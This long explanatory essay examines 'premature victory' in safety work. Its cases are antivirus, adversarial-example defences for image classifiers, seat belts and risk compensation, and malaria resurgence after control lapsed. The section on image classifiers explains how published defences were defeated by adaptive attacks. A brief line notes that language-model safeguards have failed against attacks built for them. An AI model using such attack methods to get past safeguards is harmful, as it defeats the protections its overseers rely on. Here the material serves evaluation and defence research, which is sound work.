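In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus "is dead". He estimated that it caught just 45% of cyberattacks (Vincent, 2014, *'Antivirus is dead' says maker of Norton software suite*). The remark attracted attention because Symantec had helped to create the industry.

Specialists were not surprised. A Cisco executive told Hackett (2014) that the whole industry had moved beyond antivirus long before. In *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)*, Hackett wrote that most of the field thought antivirus had lost its leading role seven or eight years earlier. In January 2013, NCC Group had already called the idea that antivirus was dead "certainly not new".

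Symantec stood to gain if customers believed Dye's estimate, though that does not make the estimate wrong. Dye also said the company did not think of antivirus as a moneymaker, and it then announced two new paid services to help businesses detect and respond to intruders. The research firm Gartner had forecast that this kind of work would grow from less than 10% of corporate security budgets in 2013 to 60% by 2020. Antivirus products still brought in over 40% of Symantec's revenue, but that revenue was shrinking.

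When Hackett asked him about the remark, Dye softened it to "the era of antivirus-only is over". Krebs agreed that antivirus was still useful as one of several layers of protection. In *Is Antivirus Dead?* (Schneier on Security, 2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that antivirus would not stop malware built specifically to bypass it, but would stop the unsophisticated attacks that make up the internet's "background radiation". One reader replied that antivirus had succeeded, because the old viruses that hid inside other programs had died out. The IBM study suggests that changes in computers caused much of that decline.

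Neither news article explains how Dye arrived at 45%, and the figure means little without knowing which attacks he counted. Suppose that a scanner catches a share *a* of familiar malware and a share *b* of new malware, and that a share *q* of the malware it meets is familiar. Its overall detection rate is then:

detection rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

A scanner that catches 99% of familiar malware and 5% of new malware catches 94% overall when 95% of the malware is familiar, but 45% when only 43% is familiar. Differences in the share of familiar malware help explain why published figures vary so widely. NCC Group cites a study by the security company Imperva and an Israeli university which found that antivirus stopped only 5% of malicious code.

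Antivirus did reduce harm. According to security vendor figures quoted by NCC Group, a banking Trojan (a program that steals bank details) survived for an average of 25 days on computers with antivirus, less than a third of the 81-day average on computers without it. NCC Group still found the 25 days alarming.

Still, this is only partly a case of premature victory. The companies kept improving their scanners, and their researchers warned publicly that the problem would grow. Customers who treated antivirus as sufficient fit the description better. Dye's comment about antivirus-only protection implies that some customers did, and Gartner's figure shows that businesses spent little in 2013 on finding intruders who had already got in. But a business that had never looked for intruders had no such effort to cut back, and its mistake was relying on one measure from the start.

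### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Far more malicious files now appear each day. AV-TEST's *Malware* page reports over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. These figures can't be compared directly with the three or four viruses a day of 1995, because one piece of malware can now produce a different file for each victim. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active only briefly, which leaves little time for a signature to help.

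Even so, the best products do very well in tests. J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports on a 2026 test in which the laboratory AV-Comparatives tried 16 companies' products on 400 real-world cases collected between March and June. The top three each blocked 99.8%, or all but one. Modern products also monitor what programs do, so signatures alone did not produce these scores. Nor does the result show that Dye was wrong in 2014, since he was counting different attacks and describing older software.

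Many attackers have stopped using malware. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 were free of malware, up from 51% in 2020. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses software already on the computer leaves no malicious file for a scanner to find. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, and its percentages cover only what it detected. Still, a product that blocks 99.8% of the malware in a test may be little help against most of the intrusions a business faces.

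### Defences for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "lorry". In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person would see no difference. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples. In a common test, the attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most about 3% of the full range. A classifier that labels 95% of ordinary pictures correctly can mislabel all of them after changes this small.

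Researchers proposed many defences and often reported good results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main meetings, as "teeming with defense methods". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested the defences in nine papers accepted at the conference. All nine papers claimed that their defences resisted an attacker who knew everything about the classifier except any random choices it made while running. The study left out two other papers that offered mathematical guarantees.

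They defeated six of the nine completely and one partially. The table gives the share of altered pictures that four of these defences classified correctly, first in their designers' tests and then in the new ones. The defences used different sets of pictures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Designers' test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel brightness, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
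| Transforming the picture before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | 32.8% | 0% |
| "Purifying" the picture with a second model | 46% | 9% |

All seven defences failed for the same reason. The standard attacks used the classifier's internal calculations to find small changes to a picture that would increase its error. The defences made those calculations unavailable, random or misleading, so the standard attacks stopped finding pictures that fooled the classifier. Such pictures still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them in other ways.

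The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. Their designers generated altered pictures during training and taught the classifier to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that the designers had claimed, but even the better defence labelled only 47% of altered pictures correctly. Adversarial training worked less well when combined with the brightness recoding from the first row of the table.

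Some of the warning signs were in the original papers. The brightness recoding paper reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the classifier, but only 67% against pictures prepared for a different classifier. An attacker with full access can use those same pictures, so full access should never produce a weaker attack. The result meant that the full-access test was faulty. The random resizing paper dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, and Athalye and colleagues then carried one out.

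### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The designers' main error was to test their defences only against existing attacks. In a fixed test, the testers choose attacks without regard to how the defence works. In an adaptive test, they study the finished defence and design attacks against it, limited only by the threat model, which defines what the attacker may know and change. If the designers then alter the defence, the testers have to start again with the new version.

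A little notation shows why a fixed test can flatter a defence. Let *R*(*S*) be the share of pictures that a classifier gets right under every attack in a set *S*. Adding an attack to the set can lower this share or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. If *A* is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, then for any smaller set *S* that the testers try:

*R*(*A*) ≤ *R*(*S*)

Every test gives an upper limit on how robust the classifier is, and its true robustness may be far lower. Suppose that two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the pictures, but on different halves. A tester who reports the attacks separately finds 50% accuracy both times. An attacker who can choose between them for each picture reduces accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting a picture as correctly classified only if every attack tested on it fails, instead of averaging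 accuracy for each attack separately.

The services that Krebs described ran adaptive tests for criminals, who released their malware only after scanners failed to detect it. Scoring a scanner on last month's malware is closer to a fixed test. A fixed test can mislead even without an attacker, for example if developers train an AI model on cases that closely resemble the test.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no papers on defences included an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this had solved the problem, they chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences. Almost all of these had passed adaptive tests run by their own designers.

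The researchers defeated all 13 defences, most of which had added no protection. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they published the result for every defence they chose, and the designers of 12 agreed that the attacks worked. The thirteenth team did not reply to the researchers' first message.

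The new attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and they used only techniques that researchers already knew. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without properly adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect earlier papers were partly responsible, because they usually described only the attack that finally worked, not how its inventors had found it. Designers may also have had less reason to keep trying once their own attacks failed, since they wanted their defences to hold.

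One of the 13 defences shows how hard it is to get this right. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything properly, and at first expected it to survive. They then found that the designers' attack used a slightly wrong objective. Correcting it cut accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for the other. The second version still gave some protection, though less than ordinary adversarial training.

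The designers claimed more than their evidence supported, and reviewers accepted the claims, but calling this episode a premature victory would be too harsh. The field kept working on the problem, and others exposed the mistakes within months or a few years, partly because the designers had shared their code. Hospitals took much longer to learn the limits of penicillin, and the delay harmed patients.

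### What testers now expect

Athalye and colleagues asked designers to state a realistic threat model, make claims specific enough for others to check, release their code and finish with an adaptive test. They also proposed ways to check the test itself. One is to let the attacker change a picture without limit. Every attack should then succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture altogether. If a defence still appears to survive, the attack is not working properly. The pockmark surveys provided a similar check on smallpox searches by revealing which teams had not looked carefully.

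Tramèr and colleagues added that nobody can automate an adaptive test, because no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences. They advised testers to start with the simplest attack that targets the whole defence. They also published their failed attempts along with the successful ones so others could learn the process.

Mathematical guarantees avoid some of these problems because they cover every attack within a stated limit, including ones nobody has invented, but they don't cover attacks beyond it. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that exceeded the limit with changes that were still hard for a person to see. The classifier gave the wrong answer and certified it as safe. The mathematics was correct, but the limit on the size of a change was a poor measure of what people can notice.

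Researchers have largely adopted these norms, at least nominally. The 2021 survey found that testing against adaptive attacks was quickly becoming the convention. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the higher standard has greatly reduced the number of weak defences that gain attention, and that adversarial training is one of the few methods to keep any advantage under it. This is the paper's impression, not a count like the one from 2020. That count also showed that papers can include adaptive tests but do them badly, so a better measure is how many defences survive attacks by someone other than their designer. Researchers have since found the same weakness in safeguards for language models, some of which stopped standard attacks but failed against attacks designed for them.

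## Seat belts: when people respond to protection by taking more risk

Drivers could undo the benefit of a safety device themselves, whereas bacteria and malware writers get past a defence from the outside. A driver who feels safer in a seat belt might drive faster, follow the car in front more closely or pay less attention. Taking more risk because one feels better protected is called risk compensation. Seat belts are the usual example, although most of the evidence suggests that they change people's driving very little.

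### A formula for how much protection survives

Leonard Evans, a physicist who spent his career at General Motors, set out a formula for this in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Engineers first estimate how much a device would improve safety if everyone went on driving as before. The real improvement is then:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × engineering change

Evans called *f* human behaviour feedback. Suppose 1,000 people a year die in crashes and engineers expect a new device to cut deaths by 10%, saving 100 lives.

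| *f* | How drivers respond | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They drive as before | 100 fewer |
| −0.2 | Extra risk uses up a fifth of the benefit | 80 fewer |
| −1 | Extra risk uses up all of it | No change |
| −1.5 | Extra risk outweighs the benefit | 50 more |

The value can also be positive if a device makes people more careful. Fastening a belt might remind a driver that crashes happen.

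Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it implies a motive, while the formula only compares a result with a forecast. A bad forecast can therefore look like a change in behaviour. In 1977 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) predicted that airbags would cut the risk of death for people without belts by 40%. Evans (2004), in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, put the true figure at 12%. With those figures, *f* is −0.7 even if no driver changed anything. To find out whether people take more risk, researchers have to watch them drive, or count the harm to people the device does not protect.

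### Peltzman's claim

The first American car-safety regulations, from 1966, required seat belts and other devices in every new car. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the regulations and compared that with the actual number. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant could not find any benefit. The rules seemed to have caused more crashes, but milder ones, so about as many drivers died as before.

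Peltzman reasoned that driving faster saves time, which people can use to earn money. If a crash becomes less dangerous for drivers, they take more risks. Some of the resulting harm falls on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom the car's safety equipment doesn't protect.

Leon Robertson, an injury researcher who worked at an insurers' road-safety institute in the 1970s, rejected both the theory and the result. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), he objected that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures and economic data, and had left out other data showing that the standards saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, studied trends over time, like Peltzman, and found some extra risk-taking, but concluded that the engineering benefits "appear to swamp"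 it. National trends were a poor way to settle the question because many other things were changing on the roads at the same time.

### What happened after belt laws

Belt laws offered a better test because they made many people start wearing belts on a known date. Researchers observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after its law took effect, and in Nova Scotia, where that law did not apply. They recorded drivers' speeds, how closely they followed the car ahead, the gaps they left when turning and what they did at yellow lights. None of these measures showed Newfoundland's drivers taking more risk.

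The researchers also compared drivers in England eight or nine months after a belt law with drivers a year earlier. Drivers took sharp bends more slowly after the law. Women drove faster on straight two-lane roads, but men did not. Speeds on four-lane roads and following distances did not change. These mixed results are hard to read as a general response to feeling safer.

Deaths outside cars are another test of whether belts make drivers reckless, since reckless drivers should kill more pedestrians and cyclists. An analysis of all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 found that belt laws had reduced deaths inside cars by about as much as engineering estimates implied. It also found weak evidence of more deaths among some people outside cars. The increase was small compared with the number of lives saved, but the researchers warned that drivers might need several more years to adjust fully.

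The economists Cohen and Einav later studied a longer period in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using data from the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's law, the first, took effect in December 1984, and by the end of the period every state except New Hampshire had passed one. Their data also included how many people wore belts, mostly from observers who counted belt wearers at junctions.

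Cohen and Einav found that states where more people wore belts had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars. Some earlier researchers had taken similar results as evidence of the risk compensation Peltzman proposed, but people may wear belts because their roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states, such as climate. They then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, making the laws what economists call an instrumental variable. This method works if the laws affected deaths only through belt use, and if rising deaths did not prompt states to pass the laws. Cohen and Einav argued that the timing of the laws depended mostly on state politics, and they found no sign that the laws followed a trend in deaths.

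With these corrections, a 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. The effect on deaths outside may not be zero, but the study's figures allow a rough limit on its size. About 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside. If belt use rose by 10%, the main estimate implies about 465 fewer deaths inside, while the 95% range for deaths outside runs from about 140 fewer to about 100 more. Even 100 more deaths outside would offset only about a fifth of the reduction inside.

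One of Cohen and Einav's results does fit risk compensation. Some states let police stop a driver for not wearing a belt, while others let them fine the driver only after a stop for another offence. In one version of the analysis, deaths among people outside cars were about 9% higher under the stricter kind of law. The effect disappeared in another version. They doubted that risk compensation was the cause, but could not explain the result.

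Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government estimated 5,536. They attributed the difference to how belt use was measured, rather than to reckless driving. The government had used the rate among drivers in fatal crashes, while Cohen and Einav used the rate on the road.

Evans had concluded from earlier evidence that *f* for belt laws lies between −0.1 and 0.2. A law that should save 100 lives would then save between 90 and 120. Peltzman now calls his 1975 research "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He also says he never advised anyone against wearing a belt. He still believes that every safety rule provokes some offsetting behaviour, and that the real dispute is about how much.

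### Changes that drivers can feel

Drivers seem to have responded much more strongly to anti-lock brakes. These brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, which usually shortens the stopping distance and makes the car easier to control. One researcher predicted from German crash records that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Other researchers then randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without them. Evans reports that the two groups had about the same number of crashes overall. Drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and they seemed to take less care on snow and ice.

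*f* in the Munich trial was about −1 when measured by the number of crashes, so the crash count alone showed no benefit from the brakes. But the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, though by less than forecast.

An experiment on private roads measured more directly how much added safety drivers give up by taking more risk. Drivers waited at a junction and chose the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car. When their car accelerated faster, they had an extra half-second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of it.

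Pedestrians may respond to protection too. Over five years, drivers hit 177 people on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but even after adjusting for that, pedestrians were hit there about twice as often. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the counts what the pedestrians were thinking, and slower or more vulnerable people may have preferred the painted crossings.

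Evans concluded from these cases that drivers respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes or tyres, but not to changes they never notice, such as steel beams inside the doors. Drivers notice a seat belt, but it affects only what happens in a crash, and on an ordinary journey a fatal crash seems too remote to influence how people drive. If Evans is right, the small response to belts is a poor guide to how people will respond to devices that change how a car handles.

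The psychologist Gerald Wilde went much further than Peltzman. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, drivers have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it, so *f* should always end up at −1. Evans pointed out that *f* was not −1 in most of the cases he had reviewed. He added that the US traffic death rate per mile in 1921 was more than ten times the 1988 rate, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed target.

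Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to trade extra protection for speed, because going slightly faster can win a race. Economists who studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, reported more crashes after it made head and neck restraints compulsory in 2001. But racing is a doubtful guide to ordinary driving. By Evans's figures, drivers in the Indianapolis 500 race have died at 1,400 times the average rate per mile on public roads.

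Drivers can feel what driver-assistance systems do. Evans wrote in 1991 that his greatest risk of a rear-end collision had come as a passenger in a car demonstrating an experimental radar brake. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported that drivers multitasked more when a system steered and controlled the speed for them. It also found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes. Distraction may have cancelled out a safety benefit, or the systems may have offered little to begin with. Automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is imminent, has a better record.

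Protection can also attract more people into danger. This is called the levee effect, after the banks that keep rivers off low-lying land. Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years, an average of 10 houses a year. A levee that holds back everything except a once-in-a-century flood cuts the average to 1. But the land now looks safe, so people build on it. Once there are 1,000 houses behind the levee, the average is back to 10 and *f* is −1. With 2,000 houses it is 20, twice the original damage.

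The damage also comes all at once, perhaps after decades in which the levee seemed to have solved the problem. Building behind a levee can still make sense, because people can use the land in the years without a flood. But it is a mistake if they build because they believe the risk has gone. A developer might make a similar mistake by giving an AI agent wider permissions because it scored well on safety tests.

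Under the four conditions, seat belts are a weak example of premature victory. They reduced deaths, drivers hardly became less careful, and most of the benefit remained. People who cited risk compensation against belt laws were weighing a small, uncertain harm against a large, well-measured benefit. The Munich trial is a good reason to check for compensation with each new device, but it does not show how large the effect will be for a different one.

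### Did the United States rely too much on devices?

Evans made a more serious charge against American road-safety policy as a whole. Before the mid-1960s the United States had the safest traffic in the world, whether measured by deaths per vehicle or per mile. Other rich countries then improved much faster. Evans compared the changes between 1979 and 2002:

| Country | Deaths | Deaths per registered vehicle |
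|---|---|---|
| United States | −16% | −46% |
| Britain | −46% | −67% |
| Canada | −50% | −64% |
| Australia | −51% | −72% |

Evans estimated that about 200,000 fewer Americans would have died over the period if the country had kept pace with the other three. He blamed a preoccupation with vehicles, especially airbags, which he thought had distracted officials from belt laws, drunk driving and speed. Ontario's belt law, the first in Canada, took effect in January 1976, almost nine years before New York's. Evans attributed 96,000 deaths to the delay, assuming that Americans would otherwise have worn belts as often as Canadians did.

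The airbag's history supports part of this. Joan Claybrook, who became head of NHTSA in 1977, wanted to make airbags compulsory. According to an aide, she liked to say it was easier to get 20 car companies to do something than 200 million Americans. In its plan, her agency even counted the money carmakers would save by leaving out seat belts.

There were reasons for doubt at the time. In 1973 General Motors published a study in which engineers examined crashes that had killed 706 people and judged that airbags would have saved 18% of those in the front seats. NHTSA, which was forecasting 40%, dismissed the company as an interested party. General Motors did have an interest, but its estimate, though still too high, was much closer than NHTSA's to the later figure of 12%. In 1974 Swedish researchers reported on tests in which pigs stood in for children leaning against an airbag, and the airbag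 killed the pig in eight of 24 trials.

Officials were clearly too confident in the airbag, and people probably died because belt laws came late. But this was not quite a case of declaring victory too early, which people do after they have seen the harm fall. Hardly any cars had airbags in 1977, so the officials were relying on a forecast.

Evans, in *Traffic Fatality Reductions* (2014), repeated the comparison with 25 countries, measuring each one's deaths in 2011 against its own worst year. All 25 had improved more than the United States. Since 1972, deaths had fallen 41% in the United States and 81% in the Netherlands. Growth in American driving explains little of the gap. If American deaths had fallen by the same percentage as Britain's, about 13,000 Americans would have died in 2011 instead of 32,367. If American deaths per kilometre driven had fallen by the same percentage as Britain's,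 about 15,700 would have died.

In *Traffic Safety* (2005), a review of Evans's book, Robertson criticized these comparisons as crude for not adjusting for changes in the population, where people drove or what they drove. Americans had bought many more pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), some of which rolled over easily. The federal government had also increased its road-safety grants to the states during the years when Evans said it was neglecting drivers.

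The two men then argued in bad-tempered letters (Evans and Robertson, 2005). Robertson pointed out that correcting for the number of vehicles narrowed the gap with Canada from 16% versus 50% to 46% versus 64%, and thought other adjustments might close it. Evans had argued in an earlier letter that Canadians drove much the same mix of vehicles. Robertson accepted that the United States had been late to pass belt laws, but attributed the delay to state politicians arguing about personal freedom at a time when most people opposed such laws. Evans blamed lawyers who profited from suing carmakers. Both men had possible conflicts of interest. Evans had worked for a carmaker, and Robertson had testified in injury lawsuits, though he said he had given away the fees.

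Robertson's argument about causes is stronger. Evans offered no data linking lawsuits to road deaths, and Robertson (2014), in *Science and public health principles used to reduce road deaths*, was right that a gap between countries does not show which policy produced it. But the gap is well established. The US National Academies also found that nearly every high-income country was cutting road deaths faster than the United States, and attributed the falls in the countries it studied to lower death rates per kilometre, not to less driving. Its report noted that the federal government regulates vehicles directly but otherwise works through grants to the states, which suggests that vehicles got attention simply because the federal government controlled that part of the problem.

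The United States also kept making progress. *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death* reports about 51,000 road deaths a year around 1980 and 33,000 about three decades later, while the distance driven nearly doubled. Deaths per mile therefore fell by about two-thirds. Evans's comparison shows that the country improved more slowly than it could have, which is a serious failure but does not mean that anyone thought the problem was solved.

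The gap has since widened. *Vital Signs* (Sauber-Schatz, Ederer and colleagues, 2016) found that the American road death rate per person fell 31% between 2000 and 2013, compared with an average fall of 56% in 19 other rich countries. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths* (Naumann, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the American rate then rose 22.5% from 2013 to 2022, while the median change in 27 other countries was a fall of 19.4%. Some of the other countries also did badly, including the Netherlands, which had been Evans's model of success. Its rate rose 31%, though it was still less than a third of the American rate.

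American pedestrians fared worst, as their death rate rose 50%. Naumann and colleagues list wide, fast roads and larger vehicles among the possible causes. A pedestrian is 50 to 100% more likely to die in a collision with an SUV or pickup than with an ordinary car. More SUVs and pickups can therefore lead to more pedestrian deaths even if drivers are as careful as before, and a researcher who looked only at those deaths could mistake the increase for risk compensation.

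American road deaths have been falling again since 2021. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 36,640, down 6.7% from 2024. That was 3% more than in 2015, although the rate per mile was 4% lower, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026) reports that another 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) describes the rate per mile as the second-lowest in the country's history. Even so, the 2025 total was only 14% below the 2022 total, and in 2022 the American road death rate was three times the median of the other 27 countries.

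## Malaria: when success ends the effort behind it

After the Second World War, health workers in many countries reduced malaria to very low levels, mostly by spraying the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT to control the mosquitoes that spread the parasite. In some countries the disease became rare enough for officials to forget about it, which never happened with American road deaths, and the people paying for malaria control then had a reason to stop. Where governments or donors cut the spraying, malaria often came back.

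### Why malaria returns

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody is immune and nobody is controlling the disease. Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *A sticky situation*, distinguish it from the reproduction number under control, which is lower while people keep spraying insecticide and treating patients. Control usually doesn't change R₀, which depends on the climate, the local mosquitoes and how people live.

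If each case leads to R new ones, then after n rounds of infection:

cases = starting cases × Rⁿ

Suppose R₀ is 3 and spraying cuts R to 0.5. After ten rounds of transmission, 100,000 cases have fallen to about 100. If the spraying stops, R goes back to 3, and seven more rounds produce over 200,000 cases. Growth slows once many people carry the parasite or have become immune, and malaria settles near its old level. This can happen even if mosquitoes have not become resistant to the insecticide, because it is no longer on the walls.

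People may also be more vulnerable than they were before the control programme began. Repeated infections build up partial immunity, as Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Resurgent and delayed malaria*, and the programme interrupts this. But control can end safely if R₀ has fallen permanently because people have moved to cities, drained swamps or built houses that keep mosquitoes out.

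### A review of 75 resurgences

In *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Cohen, Smith and colleagues tried to find every documented case of malaria returning after control. In August 2011 they searched medical and WHO databases for articles in English, French or Spanish, then followed up the reference lists. They screened 927 records and kept 208. They counted a rise in malaria as a resurgence only if it lasted more than one year or season in a place where control measures had reduced the disease. They left out brief outbreaks, such as one of 22 cases in Trinidad.

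They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers then sorted all the suggested causes. Most resurgences had several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Better conditions for transmission, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 | 59% |
| Technical problems, mainly resistance to drugs or insecticides | 24 | 32% |

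Lack of money or other resources was the most common reason for a weaker programme. The paper counts 39 such cases in its summary and 37 in its main text. Complacency and poor management came next, with 32.

The evidence behind these figures is thin. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes (16%) were based on in-depth analysis, and the others were assertions. Of the 45, 27 were weaker programmes, 15 were conditions for transmission and three were technical problems. This breakdown supports the ranking of the causes but not the 91% figure. Cohen and colleagues add that people who work for a national programme may be reluctant to blame it, which would make the true share higher.

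The review also covers only places where malaria came back, as *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* (Yukich and Chitnis, 2017) points out. The review shows that control had usually weakened before a resurgence, but not how often weaker control leads to one. Yukich and Chitnis simulated what happens when a programme stops handing out insecticide-treated bed nets. Stopping was safe in only a few situations, where transmission had been low to begin with, the programme had eliminated malaria or nearly done so, and health services were good at finding and treating new cases.

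They also found one controlled study in which health workers stopped spraying before they had eliminated malaria, and the researchers reported no resurgence. Infections still climbed back to the level of a nearby unsprayed area, but this took almost ten years. Anyone who checked after two or three years might have concluded that stopping was safe.

Smith and colleagues found that malaria resurged in 36 of the 49 countries whose elimination programmes fell short, but in only four of the 50 that succeeded. Elimination leaves no local infections to spread, although travellers keep bringing the parasite back. The 30 successful countries with usable records reported about 249,000 imported cases and only about 5,000 local ones. The successful countries were richer on average and had started with less malaria, so some probably had an easier task. None of the 30 countries with records was in sub-Saharan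 Africa, where most malaria now occurs.

### How the eradication programme ended

In 1955 the World Health Assembly launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes a campaign with a fixed timetable. Teams would spray every house in a malarial area for four or five years. Then the blanket spraying would stop, and health workers would spend the next three years looking for the remaining cases. Supporters wanted to move quickly because some mosquitoes were already resistant to DDT. Critics doubted that the plan could work in places without health services, and warned that people would lose their immunity while they were protected, leaving them vulnerable if the protection lapsed.

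The planners assumed they already knew everything they needed to know. They treated more research as unnecessary, dropped older measures such as draining marshes, and preferred newly trained staff to experienced specialists who might want to adapt the plan. Funding for malaria research shrank worldwide. One scientist later recalled that the "apparent imminent demise" of the disease had removed the need to train people to study it.

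The cut in research meets all four conditions for premature victory. DDT had greatly reduced malaria, the planners treated DDT as sufficient, and research and training declined. The planners also had evidence against their view at the time. The first resistant mosquitoes had appeared in Greece in 1951, and nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. In 1939, a malaria specialist named Boyd had written that "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy".

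Managers wanted an exact rule for when to stop spraying. WHO's experts first suggested fewer than five cases per 10,000 people a year, provided that health workers tested over 10% of the population and found parasites in under 5% of the samples. They later lowered the limit to one case per 10,000 because malaria kept returning when spraying stopped at the higher limit. The experts insisted that local judgement still mattered, but managers treated meeting the numbers as sufficient.

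Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was the model country for malaria control. It had 2.8 million cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963, of which 11 came from abroad. Spraying stopped in 1964, and by 1969 there were 538,000 cases. Migration for mining and farming made the resurgence worse, but the warning signs were in the country's own records. Nájera and colleagues write that the surveillance system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration, although 30 years of experience had shown that epidemics there came in cycles.

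By then the programme was short of money. The United States had supplied over 85% of WHO's special malaria fund and stopped contributing in 1963. In 1967, as more areas had to start spraying again, the Assembly ordered a review. Two years later it accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should control it instead, but it kept eradication as the ultimate goal. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper comparing malaria with smallpox, WHO has never officially abandoned that goal.

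UNICEF and other agencies then moved their support to general health programmes because eradication had turned out to be much harder than they expected, not because they had declared victory. From 1975 to 1994, foreign aid for malaria control was less than $20 million a year, according to *The Global Health System*.

### Cuts after success and cuts for other reasons

Thailand is a clearer example of donors leaving because a programme had worked. In 1969 only 1.7% of the blood samples tested there contained malaria parasites. Foreign governments phased out their aid in 1970, and within six years the share had risen to 8.0%. Cohen and colleagues list Thailand among several cases in which donors seem to have moved their money because malaria had fallen. The donors had some grounds for confidence, because 1.7% was well under WHO's 5% limit for ending blanket spraying. But an active search for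 cases was supposed to follow the spraying, and Thai health workers were already struggling to find infections among people who travelled to and from malarial areas.

Swaziland made a similar mistake. By the 1950s people there no longer saw malaria as a public health problem. The programme's staff fell from 36 to 7 by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

Mauritius had gone further and been certified as having eliminated malaria. Health workers then stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control. After a natural disaster, malaria returned and spread from 1975 to 1982. The review gives no case numbers, and the disaster might have caused some cases anyway. But regular testing would have warned officials earlier, and dropping it meant treating the certificate as proof that malaria could not return.

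India's resurgence was much bigger but fits the definition less well, because the country ran short of supplies rather than deciding that malaria was finished. Annual cases fell from an estimated 100 million early in the twentieth century to about 100,000 by 1965, thanks largely to DDT from the US government's aid agency. When that commitment ended, India could not buy or make enough insecticide, and in 1965–66 it was more than 30% short. Cases reached 6 million by 1976. Many mosquitoes were resistant to DDT, but Cohen and colleagues do not consider this the main cause, because DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were available. Nájera and colleagues add that oil shortages had made insecticides more expensive and that unusual weather in 1975–76 helped to set off epidemics.

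In other places, control weakened for reasons that had even less to do with success:

| Place | Why control weakened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Western Kenya, 1957 | WHO-supported spraying passed to a local government that could not afford it | A "striking increase" by 1959 |
| Indonesia, early 1960s | The United States withdrew aid during political turmoil | Cases rose from under 6,000 in 1963 to 346,000 in 1973 |
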